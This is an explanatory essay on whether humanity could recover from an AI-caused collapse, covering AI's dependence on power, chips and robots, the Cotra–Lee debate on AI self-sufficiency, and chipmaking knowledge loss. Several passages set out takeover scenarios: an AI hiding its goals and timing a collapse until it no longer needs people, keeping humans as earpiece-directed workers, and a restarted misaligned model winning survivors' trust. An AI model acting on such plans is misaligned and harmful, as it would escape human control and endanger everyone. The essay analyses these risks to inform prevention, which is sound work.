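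The Forecasting Research Institute asked about catastrophe again in May and June 2026. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives separate forecasts for slow progress, in which AI is still just a capable assistant in 2030, and rapid progress, in which it can by then match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical tasks. The median expert put the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of humanity at 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100 with slow progress, and at 5% and 10% with rapid progress. Some forecasters expected smaller disasters to prompt protective laws before anything so deadly happened.

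The 2026 results do not include a forecast of extinction. If a quarter of catastrophes ended in extinction, as the earlier experts' figures suggest, the 10% chance by 2100 would split into 2.5% for extinction and 7.5% for a catastrophe with survivors. But the fraction could be higher if progress were rapid. An AI that could do any physical job would be better able to keep itself running after a collapse, and RAND thought this ability was one of four things an AI would need to kill everyone.

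The 7.5% covers disasters ranging from one that killed 11% of humanity and left more than seven billion people, which might not bring down civilisation at all, to one that left 6,000 people in a few remote valleys. It also counts these disasters equally whether the survivors are free to rebuild or live under an AI that never lets them. It is therefore not the chance of a collapse that people could recover from. Even the extinction figure includes a few cases in which people might recover, because 4,000 survivors would count as extinction under the tournament's definition but would exceed Rodriguez's genetic minimum.

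Neither forecast covers every permanent loss. If people gradually lost control of their governments and economies to AI without mass deaths, the institute would not count this as a catastrophe. Other surveys include such outcomes but combine them with extinction. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 AI researchers answered a 2023 question about the chance that AI would cause either extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 5% and the average was 16.2%. These answers don't show how many of the researchers expected survivors.

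Informal estimates are even harder to interpret. AI researchers often give a figure called p(doom), their personal guess at the chance of disaster. Some of them mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). Definitions of catastrophe also vary. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* sets the threshold at a million deaths, while the Forecasting Research Institute sets it at about 800 million.

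The wording of a question can also change the answer. In a 2023 survey by the institute, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered with a percentage, but about 1 in 15 million when they answered with odds. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) adds that experts have no track record of predicting what happens when AI reaches human level, so it is hard to know whose forecasts to trust. Rodriguez's estimates have a similar weakness, because no industrial civilisation has collapsed worldwide.

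## Whether misaligned AI could outlast the society that maintains it

Whether the survivors of an AI-caused collapse would be free to rebuild depends largely on how long the AI's machines would keep working without the people who now supply and repair them.

### What a running AI needs

Most advanced AI runs on specialised chips in data centres, which need constant electricity and cooling. People operate the power stations, deliver their fuel and replace broken parts. Other people make the parts and mine the metals for them. If all this work stopped, the AI would lose some of what it needs within days and the rest over several years.

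| What the AI needs | What would probably happen without people |
|---|---|
| Grid electricity | Fails within days or weeks |
| Cooling | Stops when the power does, and the chips overheat or switch off |
| Spare parts | Run out over weeks or years, depending on the part |
| Working chips | Wear out in about 5 to 7 years, or perhaps decades with great care |
| New chips | Production stops almost at once, because it relies on mines, fabs (chip factories) and transport in many countries |

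Backup generators could keep a data centre going after the grid failed, but only until their fuel ran out. Dams and solar farms need no fuel, so an AI that could draw power directly from one of them might last much longer.

In 2023, AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, argued that an AI that killed everyone would probably destroy itself too, because nobody would be left to run the grid or make new chips. It was replying to Yudkowsky, who had written that losing a conflict with a powerful AI would be at least as deadly as everyone on Earth suddenly dying. The lifetime of five to seven years in the table is AI Impacts' figure for graphics processing units, the chips that most AI systems use.

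A clever AI might work out how to do all these jobs itself. But AI Impacts thinks the AI would be risking its own future unless it practised first, and people would notice an AI running a chip factory much more easily than one hiding its goals. The AI could try to force or persuade skilled workers to help, but it would need a great many of them to cooperate, all over the world. A commenter objects that AI Impacts exaggerates these difficulties because it never seriously tries to solve them from the AI's side.

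The argument applies best to an AI that plans ahead and wants to survive. Such an AI would have a reason to wait until it no longer needed people before causing a collapse. An early collapse is therefore more likely to come from an AI that miscalculated, or from people who used an obedient AI as a weapon. In either case, the AI would probably stop when the grid did. An AI that had planned the collapse for years would be much more likely to keep running.

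### A few machines on solar power

Critics of this argument reply with a thought experiment. Everyone on Earth dies at once, but an AI about as intelligent as the mathematician John von Neumann keeps running on a chip with its own solar panel, and it controls two robots. Whenever the robots find another chip and panel, the AI can run another copy of itself. If one robot breaks, the other can repair it. Solar panels can last 30 years, and chips might last for decades if the AI kept them cool and free of dust.

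Learning to make new chips would take a long time, but the AI would have no competitors and could use methods too slow for a commercial factory. For example, it could draw circuits with a beam of electrons and make up for the low speed by building a huge number of machines.

Finding enough power looks manageable. If a chip uses 700 watts continuously, and a 400-watt solar panel averages a sixth of that output because of darkness and cloud, the AI would need about 10.5 panels per chip, plus batteries. An AI running on eight chips would need 84 panels, which its robots could take from a few roofs.

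The robots are a bigger problem, since they would have to climb onto those roofs, rewire the panels and repair each other with whatever parts they found. In the thought experiment, there is also nobody alive to interfere. After a collapse with survivors, people would want the same panels and batteries, and they could easily defeat an AI with two robots if they knew where it was.

On Rodriguez's estimates, the descendants of foragers would need at least a century to regain industry. An AI in this position that never learned to make chips would probably have stopped running by then, even if it made each chip last 40 years. To hold people back permanently, it would have to rebuild its own industry before its chips wore out. If some survivors kept their factories, the danger would be more immediate, because they could come into conflict with the AI while its machines still worked.

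### When AI might need nobody

Self-sufficient AI would not face this deadline. In January 2026, Cotra proposed that AI systems would count as self-sufficient if they could go on making copies of themselves indefinitely after every human suddenly died. Their robots would have to maintain the power stations and data centres. They would also have to mine very pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch circuits on them, and construct new buildings and power stations for the finished chips. Over time, the AI would need to cope with shortages, its own pollution and rare events such as geomagnetic storms.

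If people were still running the power stations when they died, there might be too few robots in place to take over, even if AI were capable of the work. Cotra expects the gap between AI being able to do such work and actually doing it to be short, because AI companies and chipmakers would race to automate their own work. She thinks a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and more likely than not will exist within ten, by early 2036.

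An AI could suppress survivors without meeting the whole definition, since it would need to replace its worn-out machines but not to grow. Cotra also thinks AI systems could take over the world and keep firm control of it while they still relied on people for important physical work.

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a 2026 debate in the magazine *Asterisk*, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes about AI and robotics, disagree by decades about when AI could become self-sufficient. Lee puts the chance of this happening within 20 years at less than 10%. His median forecast is 50 years, and he gives a 10% to 20% chance that it will never happen. If an AI caused a collapse in 2040, the chance that it could keep running without humans would be above 50% on Cotra's forecast and below 10% on Lee's.

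Lee's caution comes from years of reporting on machines that worked well but spread slowly. Six years before the debate, he saw small wheeled robots delivering lunches on a university campus and wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. The company behind them has grown a great deal since, but the robots are still not everywhere.

### Hands and repairs

Cotra and Lee agree that today's humanoid robots are not very useful. Cotra suspects the main problem is their control software. Lee thinks the robots' bodies are also far behind human ones. A human hand is full of touch sensors and can grip an object firmly without crushing it. It also heals, and with food and rest a human body can work for decades.

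Tesla's Optimus robot has both kinds of problem. According to Clubic's *Tesla : des employés ont rechigné à former les robots humanoïdes Optimus*, each hand and forearm contains more than 100 screws and other small parts, which the assembly machines sometimes misalign, and the touch sensors are unreliable. Optimus also takes several days to learn a basic task and behaves unpredictably in new situations, and better hands would not fix either problem.

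Robot hands are improving. *Dexterous robot hand learns the delicate art of silk embroidery* (Kardoudi, 2026) describes a Chinese hand that learned from a master embroiderer to split strands of silk, thread a needle and stitch. This is strong evidence that a machine can make very fine movements, but much weaker evidence that the same hand could repair pumps every day for ten years, which is closer to what a self-sufficient AI would need.

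Lee thinks durability matters as much as dexterity. He imagines a robot that has to go back to the factory after a week because an elbow motor has worn out. *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (Lambert, 2026) reports a similar concern at Tesla, where Elon Musk's list of unsolved problems included making sure the Optimus robot doesn't wear out after a month of use. Lee thinks cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could still do most jobs if the machines they worked on had bigger knobs.

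### How many robots

Lee expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a good prototype to 100 million or a billion affordable robots. Cotra replies that production is already growing, so the remaining question is how many robots an AI would need. She thinks a reasonably large AI civilisation would need millions of robots to do its physical work.

In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate that the world made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025 and that output was doubling every six months. They warn against extending this trend, because it started from almost nothing and most buyers wanted the robots for research or publicity. Precision gears are the tightest limit on production, and the world makes enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year if none go to other uses.

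Denain and Rivière also consider what would happen if robots suddenly became good enough for most manual work at the end of 2027. Companies would need much of 2028 to build factories. By the end of 2030, they could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year, and plausibly 5 to 10 million.

How many robots this gives an AI depends on how long each one lasts. Once production has been steady for a while,

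number of working robots = robots made each year × average working life in years

If factories make 3 million robots a year and each lasts a month, only 250,000 are working at any time. If each lasts five years, 15 million are working. That takes the total from below Cotra's figure of millions to well above it, so making robots last longer could matter more than building many new factories.

Denain and Rivière assume that human engineers, managers and workers run the factories, and they leave out robots that build other robots. Such robots could make growth before a collapse faster than Denain and Rivière estimate, and the AI would depend on them afterwards. By their figures, making 10 million humanoids a year would take 40,000 to 120,000 factory staff, whereas a self-sufficient AI would have to run its factories without any human staff.

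There are still few humanoid robots. *Tesla Wants to Build 20,000 Optimus Robots a Week* (Gil, 2026) reports that Tesla made several hundred robots a week in August 2026. Alex Zhou, who founded a company that makes robot hands, estimates that the number of humanoids doing real work worldwide is in the low thousands (Nexithon Technologies, *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger*, 2026).

Customers' plans are also much more modest than Tesla's. The logistics company GXO may put up to 1,000 humanoids in its warehouses over four years if trials go well, according to Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026). Reuters' *Humanoid to deploy up to 2,000 robots at Schaeffler plants* (2026) describes one of the largest factory plans, which runs to 2032. These plans fit Lee's forecast better than Cotra's. However, companies based them on the robots they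 expect to be able to buy, and a large improvement in software could quickly make the plans out of date.

### Factories without workers

Counting humanoids may understate how much work machines can do alone, because much of that work doesn't require legs. In iDNES.cz's *Čínský Linkerbot míří na valuaci 6 miliard dolarů, sází na robotické ruce*, Linkerbot's Zhou says many Chinese factories attach the company's hands to robot arms they already own. Linkerbot made 5,000 hands a month in spring 2026 and was developing production lines on which robot hands make more hands.

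Some factories already run with very few people. La Gaceta's *A oscuras y sin empleados* describes a Philips plant in the Netherlands where 128 robot arms and nine people make electric shavers. At a plant in Japan owned by the robot maker FANUC, robots can assemble new robots for 30 days with nobody inside. Heavier industry is moving the same way. *探访“黑灯工厂”* (Wu and Hong, 2026), an article for China's Xinhua news agency, reports on a visit to an ore-processing plant that staff control from a room two kilometres away.

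All of these factories depend on people. The nine workers at the Philips plant check quality, repair the arms and reprogram them for new products, and other people supply the electricity and raw materials. Thirty days is a long time for a factory to run alone, but an AI would need whole supply chains to run without people for decades.

Lee expects specialised machines to take over 95% to 99% of the work in many jobs and people to do the rest. That would save a business nearly all the wages, but if an AI had killed its workers, even an undone 1% could stop the factory. Lee also doubts that AI would have the tacit knowledge that chipmaking depends on, which people pass on by working together. Cotra expects companies to train AI on these tasks because automating them would be profitable, and expects later systems to be better at learning unfamiliar jobs by trial and error.

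Cotra also sees a route to self-sufficiency that hardly depends on robot factories, so progress with robot hands doesn't indicate how likely it is. A superintelligent AI might direct laboratory research that produced tiny, partly biological machines able to copy themselves. Lee accepts that a clever enough AI would probably find something of this kind, but thinks it could take decades.

### An AI that keeps people as workers

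An AI might keep some people alive to work for it until it could do everything itself. Cotra guesses that today's AI systems need tens of millions of people to sustain them, and Lee agrees. Cotra thinks the number might eventually fall to thousands, with millions of robots doing most of the physical work. These people could be unskilled, wearing cameras on their heads and taking instructions from the AI through earpieces.

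Lee thinks a society like this could exist a decade or more before robots can replace people, but that it would need far more than a few thousand workers, because people mend cables on poles, crawl under buildings and work in mines all over the world. If the AI needed metal from a mine in Chile, somebody would have to be at that mine. He also doubts that people would tolerate such a society.

Survivors would have much more power in Lee's version. Tens of millions of workers could cripple the AI by refusing to work, and it would have to keep farms and hospitals running for them. If it later broke down, they would have working power stations and people who knew how to run them, so they could recover much faster than foragers. A few thousand workers would be easier to guard or bribe. If they had spent their lives following instructions from an earpiece, they might also know little about how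 the machines around them worked.

Neither arrangement would necessarily last. An AI trying to keep control would have good reason to make its workers build the robots that would replace them, so people's best chance to resist would come early.

### Damaged systems that still interfere

An AI too badly damaged to rule the world could still make rebuilding dangerous. Armed drones might go on guarding a dam, or hostile software might attack any computer that people connected to a network. Jack Clark, who writes a newsletter about AI research, reports that researchers have demonstrated an AI program that can sustain itself and spread between computers. Such a program would need computers with power, so survivors would have little to fear from it until they started rebuilding their networks.

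Even a small yearly danger adds up if rebuilding is slow. Suppose leftover AI systems have a constant 0.1% chance each year of ending the recovery, for instance by destroying the largest group of survivors who still have industry. The yearly chances of avoiding this multiply, as in Rodriguez's calculation for natural extinction, so the chance of avoiding it is 90% over 100 years but only 37% over 1,000. Survivors who kept their engineers and libraries would rebuild faster, so they would face much less danger overall than those who had to start again from farming.

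But the risk would stay constant only if the systems could repair and replace themselves. Otherwise, they would gradually run out of working parts. The table compares a constant risk with one that halves every 20 years, a figure chosen only for illustration.

| Chance of ending the recovery in the first year | Later risk | Odds of avoiding it for 100 years | For 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Constant | 90% | 37% |
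| 0.1% | Halves every 20 years | 97% | 97% |
| 1% | Constant | 37% | Under 0.01% |
| 1% | Halves every 20 years | 75% | 75% |

If the risk fades, nearly all the danger comes in the first century, and survivors who get through it can take as long as they need to recover. Over 1,000 years, they would be better off facing a risk that starts at 1% and fades than a constant risk of 0.1%. An AI that can maintain itself is therefore much more dangerous to a slow recovery than one that is initially stronger but wears out.

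### Models that survivors restart

A trained AI model is a set of computer files, so a copy could survive after every machine that ran it had stopped. Survivors might restart it to learn how to repair a turbine or make antibiotics, perhaps without knowing that it had caused the collapse. This might speed up recovery if the collapse happened because people misused an obedient model, but a misaligned model would still have the goals that led to the disaster.

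Survivors could probably do this only in the first few decades, while some of the old chips still worked. After that, they would have to wait until someone could make suitable chips again, and by then most of the old disks and tapes would be unreadable unless people had kept copying them.

A restarted model would also be much weaker than it was before the collapse. It might have one small group of users, a few machines and no robots, and its users could cut off its electricity. It would probably have to win their trust and wait for them to rebuild the industry it needed, so the danger would grow as they recovered.

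### Why the date of the collapse matters

The less AI depends on people, the harder it will be to recover from a collapse that AI causes. This is a reason to accept one premise of an unusual argument in the philosophy paper *AI safety: a climb to Armageddon?* (Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, 2025).

The paper imagines a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk can't prevent the fall, but it will let her climb higher first, so it is kinder to refuse. Cappelen and colleagues apply the same reasoning to AI:

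1. A serious AI failure, which they define as one directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths, is certain to happen eventually.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the expected result.
3. Safety measures postpone the first failure until AI is more powerful.
4. People should not do things that they expect to make matters worse.

It follows that people should not make AI safer. Cappelen and colleagues present the argument as a puzzle because most readers will want to reject its conclusion but may struggle to say which premise is wrong.

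The second premise is plausible here. If an AI caused a collapse while it still needed tens of millions of workers, it would probably stop running before the survivors' descendants had rebuilt their industry. A self-sufficient AI might run indefinitely. There could be exceptions, such as a later AI that cared more about people, but the premise is only about what to expect on average.

The first premise is easier to doubt. Optimists think safety could improve faster than the danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues reply that every safeguard relies on fallible people and devices, and that preventing all harm is much harder than causing some. This makes failure likely, but not certain, if people keep building more powerful systems for long enough.

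People could also try to limit the damage from a failure. Cappelen and colleagues doubt, for similar reasons, that people could limit it enough, but accept that some measures might both prevent failures and reduce their damage. One such measure might be to keep human workers essential to power stations and chip factories. This would give people a way to stop an AI during a takeover, and if they failed, the AI would be less likely to outlast the collapse.

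Readers of an abstract posted online object that the paper by Cappelen and colleagues assumes its conclusion and overlooks the main proposal of campaigners such as Yudkowsky, which is to halt the development of more powerful AI. The second objection is convincing against the third premise, because a halt would limit AI's power and so the harm a failure could cause. But it is not entirely fair to the paper, which mentions bans on some AI research as a possible response.

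Another objection is that the argument covers only the first failure. Suppose humanity would lose 10% of its long-term prospects in an early collapse, because the AI would soon stop, and 90% in a late one, because the AI would keep running. Suppose also that preventing the early collapse leaves a 50% chance of the late one. Humanity would then keep, on average, 1 − 0.5 × 0.9, or 55%, of its prospects if it prevented the early collapse, compared with 90% if it did not.

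If the early collapse happens instead, humanity keeps 90% of its prospects but may still suffer the late collapse after rebuilding, with probability *y*. On average, it then keeps 0.9 × (1 − 0.9*y*) of its prospects, which is more than 55% only if *y* is below about 43%. Even leaving aside the deaths it would cause, the early collapse would be the better outcome only if it reduced the chance of a late one from 50% to less than about 43%.

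## Whether chip manufacture and technical knowledge could be regained

Survivors could rebuild farms, railways and power stations long before they could make an advanced computer chip. Few places can make the best chips today, and much of the skill exists only in the people who do the work.

### How factories make advanced chips

A chip is a small piece of silicon that can carry many billions of tiny electrical switches called transistors. Manufacturers purify the silicon until it has less than about one foreign atom in a billion, grow it into a large crystal and slice the crystal into thin discs called wafers. A chip factory, or fab, then builds circuits on each wafer in dozens of layers. For each layer, machines coat the wafer with a light-sensitive chemical, project a pattern onto it, and use the pattern as a stencil to etch material away or add more. A wafer can go through more than a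 thousand steps over about three months, and at almost any step a speck of dust or a slightly wrong temperature can ruin it. Engineers may spend a year or more raising a new fab's yield, which is the share of its chips that work.

The lithography machines, which project circuit patterns onto silicon, are the hardest part to copy. The most advanced ones use extreme ultraviolet light. A laser hits droplets of molten tin about 50,000 times a second, turning them into a hot gas that gives off the light. Almost perfectly smooth mirrors then focus it. All this happens in a vacuum, because air would absorb the light. Only ASML, a Dutch company, sells these machines. Each has more than 100,000 parts, and ASML relies on about 5,000 suppliers, including Zeiss in Germany for the mirrors. Nikon and Canon in Japan make older kinds of lithography machine, which are good enough for less advanced chips.

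Most of the fabs that use ASML's best machines are in Taiwan. Klingler-Vidra (2026), in *How Taiwan came to dominate the global chip industry*, reports that one firm, the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company or TSMC, makes over 90% of the world's most advanced chips. TSMC also had 69.9% of the market for chips made under contract in 2025, with almost ten times the sales of Samsung, its closest rival, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC rides AI wave to net nearly 70% of global foundry market* (2026). It does have competitors at the leading edge. TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) notes that Intel and Samsung both brought out 2-nanometre devices early in 2026. (Names like this no longer describe the size of any part of the chip, but a smaller number means a newer generation.)

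The location of the fabs matters for recovery. In 2023, Taiwan had 68% of the world's capacity to make chips of the 16-nanometre generation or newer, the United States 12%, South Korea 11% and China 8%, according to Evertiq. All four are in the Northern Hemisphere. Rodriguez expects people to do best after a nuclear war in places such as New Zealand, Australia and South America. Survivors there might have enough food and electricity but no advanced fab to restart.

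### The move to Arizona

TSMC's attempt to make advanced chips in the United States is the best recent evidence on how well chipmaking skills can be transferred to another country. The company announced a $12 billion site in Phoenix, Arizona, in 2020 and has since raised its planned investment to $265 billion, according to the Hindustan Times' *Trump to break ground on TSMC Arizona expansion on Friday*. At first it could not find enough skilled people to install the equipment, and it postponed full production from 2024 to 2025. But Fortune's *TSMC's Arizona chip production yields surpass Taiwan in win for U.S. push* (2024) reports that early yields were higher than Taiwan's. According to IBTimes UK's *Trump Marks TSMC's Fifth Arizona Expansion Phase* (2026), the first fab was producing chips in volume by late 2024, a little over four years after the announcement.

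TSMC brought chipmaking to Arizona by moving people as well as machines. In 2021, American engineers went to Taiwan for a year and a half of training, according to Wccftech. Klingler-Vidra says the company also flew thousands of workers from Taiwan to Arizona, partly to train local staff. In May 2026, more than 1,000 of the Taiwanese engineers there were nearing the end of three-year postings. TrendForce expects the shortage of local talent to continue (*TSMC Flags Four Key Challenges in Arizona Buildout*, 2026).

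Taiwan had learned chipmaking in much the same way. In the 1970s, a government institute licensed manufacturing methods from the American firm RCA and trained a generation of engineers. Morris Chang, who founded TSMC in 1987, had spent decades at Texas Instruments.

TSMC's American fabs are still behind its Taiwanese ones. The company has mass-produced 2-nanometre chips in Taiwan since late 2025, but its Arizona site should start on the older 3-nanometre generation in 2027. A fab it has proposed in Texas would not make 2-nanometre chips until 2031, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC files for $22.6 billion Texas fab campus with local tax breaks*. Some of this delay may be deliberate, since Taiwan has debated limiting how advanced TSMC's foreign fabs can be.

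If a collapse spared one chipmaking region, its engineers could probably teach others within a few years. But the Arizona project had living teachers, new machines from ASML and suppliers all over the world, so it is a poor guide to what people could do without any of them.

### If the chip workers vanished

In his debate with Cotra, Lee imagines this harder case, in which everyone who works in the chip industry disappears but the machines and textbooks remain. He thinks it could take the rest of humanity decades to restart the fabs. Thousands of people in Taiwan each know something very specific, such as the settings that stop one machine from causing one fault, and much of this knowledge is not in any textbook.

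Cotra and Lee discuss the problem AI systems would face if they had to run fabs without people. Cotra replies that companies will already have trained AI on these jobs, and that AI could learn the rest from textbooks and by trial and error. This would help human survivors only if they still had a working AI that was capable and obedient. Otherwise, they would have to do the trial and error themselves. Lee admits that he does not know the industry well enough to hold a strong view, and nobody has tested his estimate of decades.

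The history of nuclear weapons offers a partial test. MacKenzie and Spinardi's *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995) argues that if bomb designers died or retired without training successors, rebuilding the weapons would be more like inventing them again. Their newspaper article *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* gives the main evidence. In June 1945, the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb. Soviet physicists were among the best in Europe, and Stalin gave the project top priority, but copying the bomb took them four years, slightly longer than the Americans had needed to create it. Britain also took longer than the Americans when it tried to copy the bomb, despite help from scientists who had worked on the original, and ended up with a noticeably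 different design.

Part of the Soviet delay came from the enormous task of producing plutonium in a country wrecked by war, rather than from a lack of tacit knowledge. The cases are also encouraging in one way, because both countries succeeded and neither took much longer than the inventors had.

The history of chips gives a rough guess at how long relearning might take. Engineers built the first transistor in 1947 and began mass-producing chips with extreme ultraviolet light in 2019, 72 years later. A society that already had the industry and scientists of the 1940s might therefore need about 70 years to return to today's chips if written knowledge saved it no time. Written knowledge would probably save some, since people would know which methods had worked and could skip the others. But the society might have far fewer researchers than the twentieth century did, which would slow it down.

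An institution can survive and still lose a technical skill, as happened with Fogbank, a secret material used in US nuclear warheads. The United States made Fogbank in the 1980s, then stopped and dismantled the plant. When it decided to make more in 2000, the responsible agency had lost nearly all its knowledge of the process, according to a Los Alamos journal article described in The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*. One difficulty was that the material needed an impurity found in the original ingredients. The first producers had never realised this, and modern purification removed the impurity.

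GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by the US government's auditors, found that problems with Fogbank, a material used in nuclear warheads, cost $69 million and delayed the first refurbished warhead by at least a year. It mostly blamed poor management. For instance, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) opened the new plant about a year late and did not test the process in an existing pilot plant as planned. In answers reprinted in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), the NNSA denied that it had forgotten the recipe but accepted that the retirement of experienced staff had made the work harder. It had been making Fogbank successfully since spring 2008, and said the new material was at least as good as the old.

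It therefore took a rich country with working laboratories about eight years to go from deciding to make one material to producing it successfully. An advanced fab depends on hundreds of specialised materials. Survivors could work on many at once, but they would have to get almost all of them right before they could make a working chip.

### Complexity and the loss of older methods

Going back to simpler technology to get round this could be difficult, as Manheim explains in *The Fragile World Hypothesis*. Firms throw out old equipment, and older techniques disappear when the workers who used them leave. A traditional farm depended on a family, a blacksmith and draught animals, whereas a modern one may depend on satellites, specialised chips and distant computers. A farmer who loses these cannot easily go back to using horses.

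Manheim hypothesises that if technology keeps developing, the systems people rely on will become so fragile that a shock big enough to cause complete collapse is almost certain. This requires three conditions. People must have no simpler systems to fall back on. Failures must be rare enough that people keep building things they could not maintain or replace in a crisis. And one failure must set off others, or many systems must depend on the same weak point.

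Some evidence supports the last condition. After the 2011 tsunami in Japan, carmakers discovered that all their suppliers of metallic paint bought pigment from a single factory, which the disaster had shut down. A study of consumer goods, health care and manufacturing firms found that 12% to 13% of their direct suppliers relied on the same companies further up the chain.

Manheim also gives a simple formula for a system that needs every one of its *N* parts. If each part has the same independent chance *F* of failing, then

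chance that the system fails = 1 − (1 − *F*)^*N*

The same formula can describe an attempt to restart a fab. Suppose the fab needs 1,000 different materials, parts and services, and survivors have a 99% chance of restoring each one. Their chance of restoring them all is 0.99^1,000, or about 1 in 23,000. A quick restart is therefore unlikely even if almost everything goes well. The chance of eventual success is higher, because survivors could find substitutes and keep trying.

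The hypothesis is less convincing if it is taken to mean that collapse is inevitable. Manheim thinks the danger is probably not yet critical, and notes that computer networks are very robust because engineers designed them to be. The paper gives examples of fragile systems but does not measure whether the world as a whole is becoming more fragile. People can still fall back on less advanced chips, which older fabs in many countries make.

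### If AI does the technical work

AI could make a restart harder by leaving fewer people who know how to do it. Manheim cites Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, who argues that competition forces organisations to take people out of automated systems. The pool of experts can become very small. When MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed American bomb designers in the 1990s, they found that only a few dozen were fully experienced. The designers used computer programs of up to a million lines but insisted that these did not replace human judgement.

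A simple calculation shows why the number of experts matters. Suppose that chipmaking needs 100 separate specialities, that *k* people know each one, and that 10% of people survive the collapse. If each person's survival is independent of everyone else's, then

chance that every speciality has a survivor = (1 − 0.9^*k*)^100

With 100 experts in each speciality, the chance that at least one survives in every speciality is 99.7%. With 50 it falls to 60%, and with 10 it is practically zero. These figures are only illustrative, because the survivors would still have to find one another and might relearn a missing speciality. But a society that used AI to cut the experts in each speciality from 100 to 10 might notice no difference until the AI stopped.

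Automation could also preserve knowledge. To train an AI to do a technician's job, a company has to record what the technician does, and some of those records might be useful to people later. However, if the company keeps only the trained model, people will lose the knowledge when they lose the machines that can run the model. There is no good evidence on whether automation would preserve more knowledge than it loses. People would be safest if some of them still did the work by hand and wrote down how they did it.

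### What would happen to the records

MacAskill expects most digital records to perish after a long collapse. Solid-state drives store data as electric charge, which leaks away, and cheaper ones may start to lose data after a few years without power. Hard disks keep data longer, but their moving parts decay. Even a readable file may be useless without the right computer and software. By the time survivors could run a data centre again, most of the old machines would no longer start.

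He is especially worried about losing knowledge of how to align AI, or make it pursue the goals its makers intend. Many survivors would know how to farm or repair an engine, but very few people do alignment research. A collapse that killed 90% to 99% of humanity would probably kill most of these researchers, and the rest would have to focus on survival.

One reader of his draft objected that a file can outlast any particular disk if people keep copying it, just as genes outlast the bodies that carry them. This is a good objection if some electronics industry survives the collapse, but a much weaker one if none does, because disks and memory sticks need chips themselves. Once the last working drives wore out, people would have nothing to copy the files onto, and they would lose the records that could help them make chips again.

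Another reader guessed that recovery would take less than a century and that some hard drives would still work by then. The same reader pointed out that books are cheap to make and easy to read, and thought the most important ideas behind modern AI might fit into one short book if its readers were willing to work out the details. That seems right about the ideas, but a trained model is far too large to print in a short book. A small language model with eight billion parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, takes up about four gigabytes at half a byte each. Printed as text, with two characters for each byte and 3,000 characters a page, it would fill about 2.7 million pages.

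People would also have strong reasons to search for old knowledge, because anyone who learned which inventions had succeeded, and in what order, could make a fortune by investing early. A society close to building advanced AI would have instruments good enough to study old disks that earlier generations could not read. The incentive and the instruments would not help if the data had already decayed, but they make it less likely that people would overlook a surviving archive for long.

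Salib, who also commented on the draft, suggests that alignment knowledge might be rediscovered even if it were lost. Many current methods for aligning AI are closely related to the methods that make it capable, so people who rediscovered one set of methods might well find the other. How much this would help depends on whether today's alignment methods would work on far more powerful systems, which is uncertain.

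Archivists have tried to make records that last longer. The GitHub Arctic Code Vault stores computer code on film designed to last 500 to 1,000 years. Researchers have also stored data in quartz glass and DNA, but survivors could not read either without sophisticated equipment. The Arch Mission Foundation, which makes archives meant to last for millions of years, has sent a library engraved in nickel to the Moon, but survivors could not reach it without a rocket. Microfilm, good paper and etched metal would suit a poor society better, because people can read them with the naked eye or a simple lens.

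An archive also has to make sense to people who may no longer speak its language. Few researchers have studied this problem. Beginning with pictures and basic skills would help, as would keeping copies in many places and giving each one to a community with a reason to keep using it. Even a well-funded laboratory doesn't rely on documents alone. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) describes both its archive of weapons research and its new ways of teaching staff.

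A language model on a small computer could be a good way for survivors to learn practical skills in the early years. It could explain how to purify water or rewind an electric motor, and unlike a book, it could answer follow-up questions. A four-gigabyte model runs on an ordinary laptop, and one 400-watt solar panel would supply enough power on average. But the model would sometimes be wrong, and survivors might have no way to check its advice before they depended on it. The laptop would also probably fail within a decade or two. Survivors would get the most from the model if they tested its instructions early and wrote down the ones that worked.

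### How much technology survivors might lose

Losing TSMC's best fabs would be very different from losing all industry. The times in the table are rough guesses based on the cases above and earlier estimates for reindustrialisation.

| What is lost | What survivors might still have | Time to regain today's chips |
|---|---|---|
| Leading-edge chips | Older fabs, the internet and some AI | Years to a few decades |
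| All chipmaking | Power stations, engines and modern chemistry | Several decades |
| All industry | Farming, scrap and books | Centuries or much longer |

If Taiwan and the Netherlands stopped producing, factories elsewhere could still make the chips in cars, phones and power stations until they ran out of spare parts. Klingler-Vidra says 2-nanometre chips perform 45% better than 7-nanometre ones and use 75% less power. Computing would therefore become slower and more expensive, though it would not return to 1950s levels. AI would not disappear either, since OpenAI trained GPT-3, a language model that could write fluent essays in 2020, on chips from the 12-nanometre generation.

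China might be in the strongest position if trade stopped, because it has worked hardest to do without foreign suppliers. It still makes only about a third of the semiconductors it needs. In March 2026, Chinese chip executives proposed raising that share to 80% by 2030, and they hope to make 7-nanometre and 14-nanometre chips entirely with Chinese equipment.

People who lost all chipmaking could still have jet aircraft, antibiotics, television and nuclear weapons, which all came before the integrated circuit. They could also start again with very simple chips, which would be far easier to make than today's advanced ones. In 2021, a young American, Sam Zeloof, made a chip with 1,200 transistors in his parents' garage, about half as many as Intel's first microprocessor had in 1971. Survivors would find this harder, because he used second-hand equipment and bought his materials from the modern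 chemical industry.

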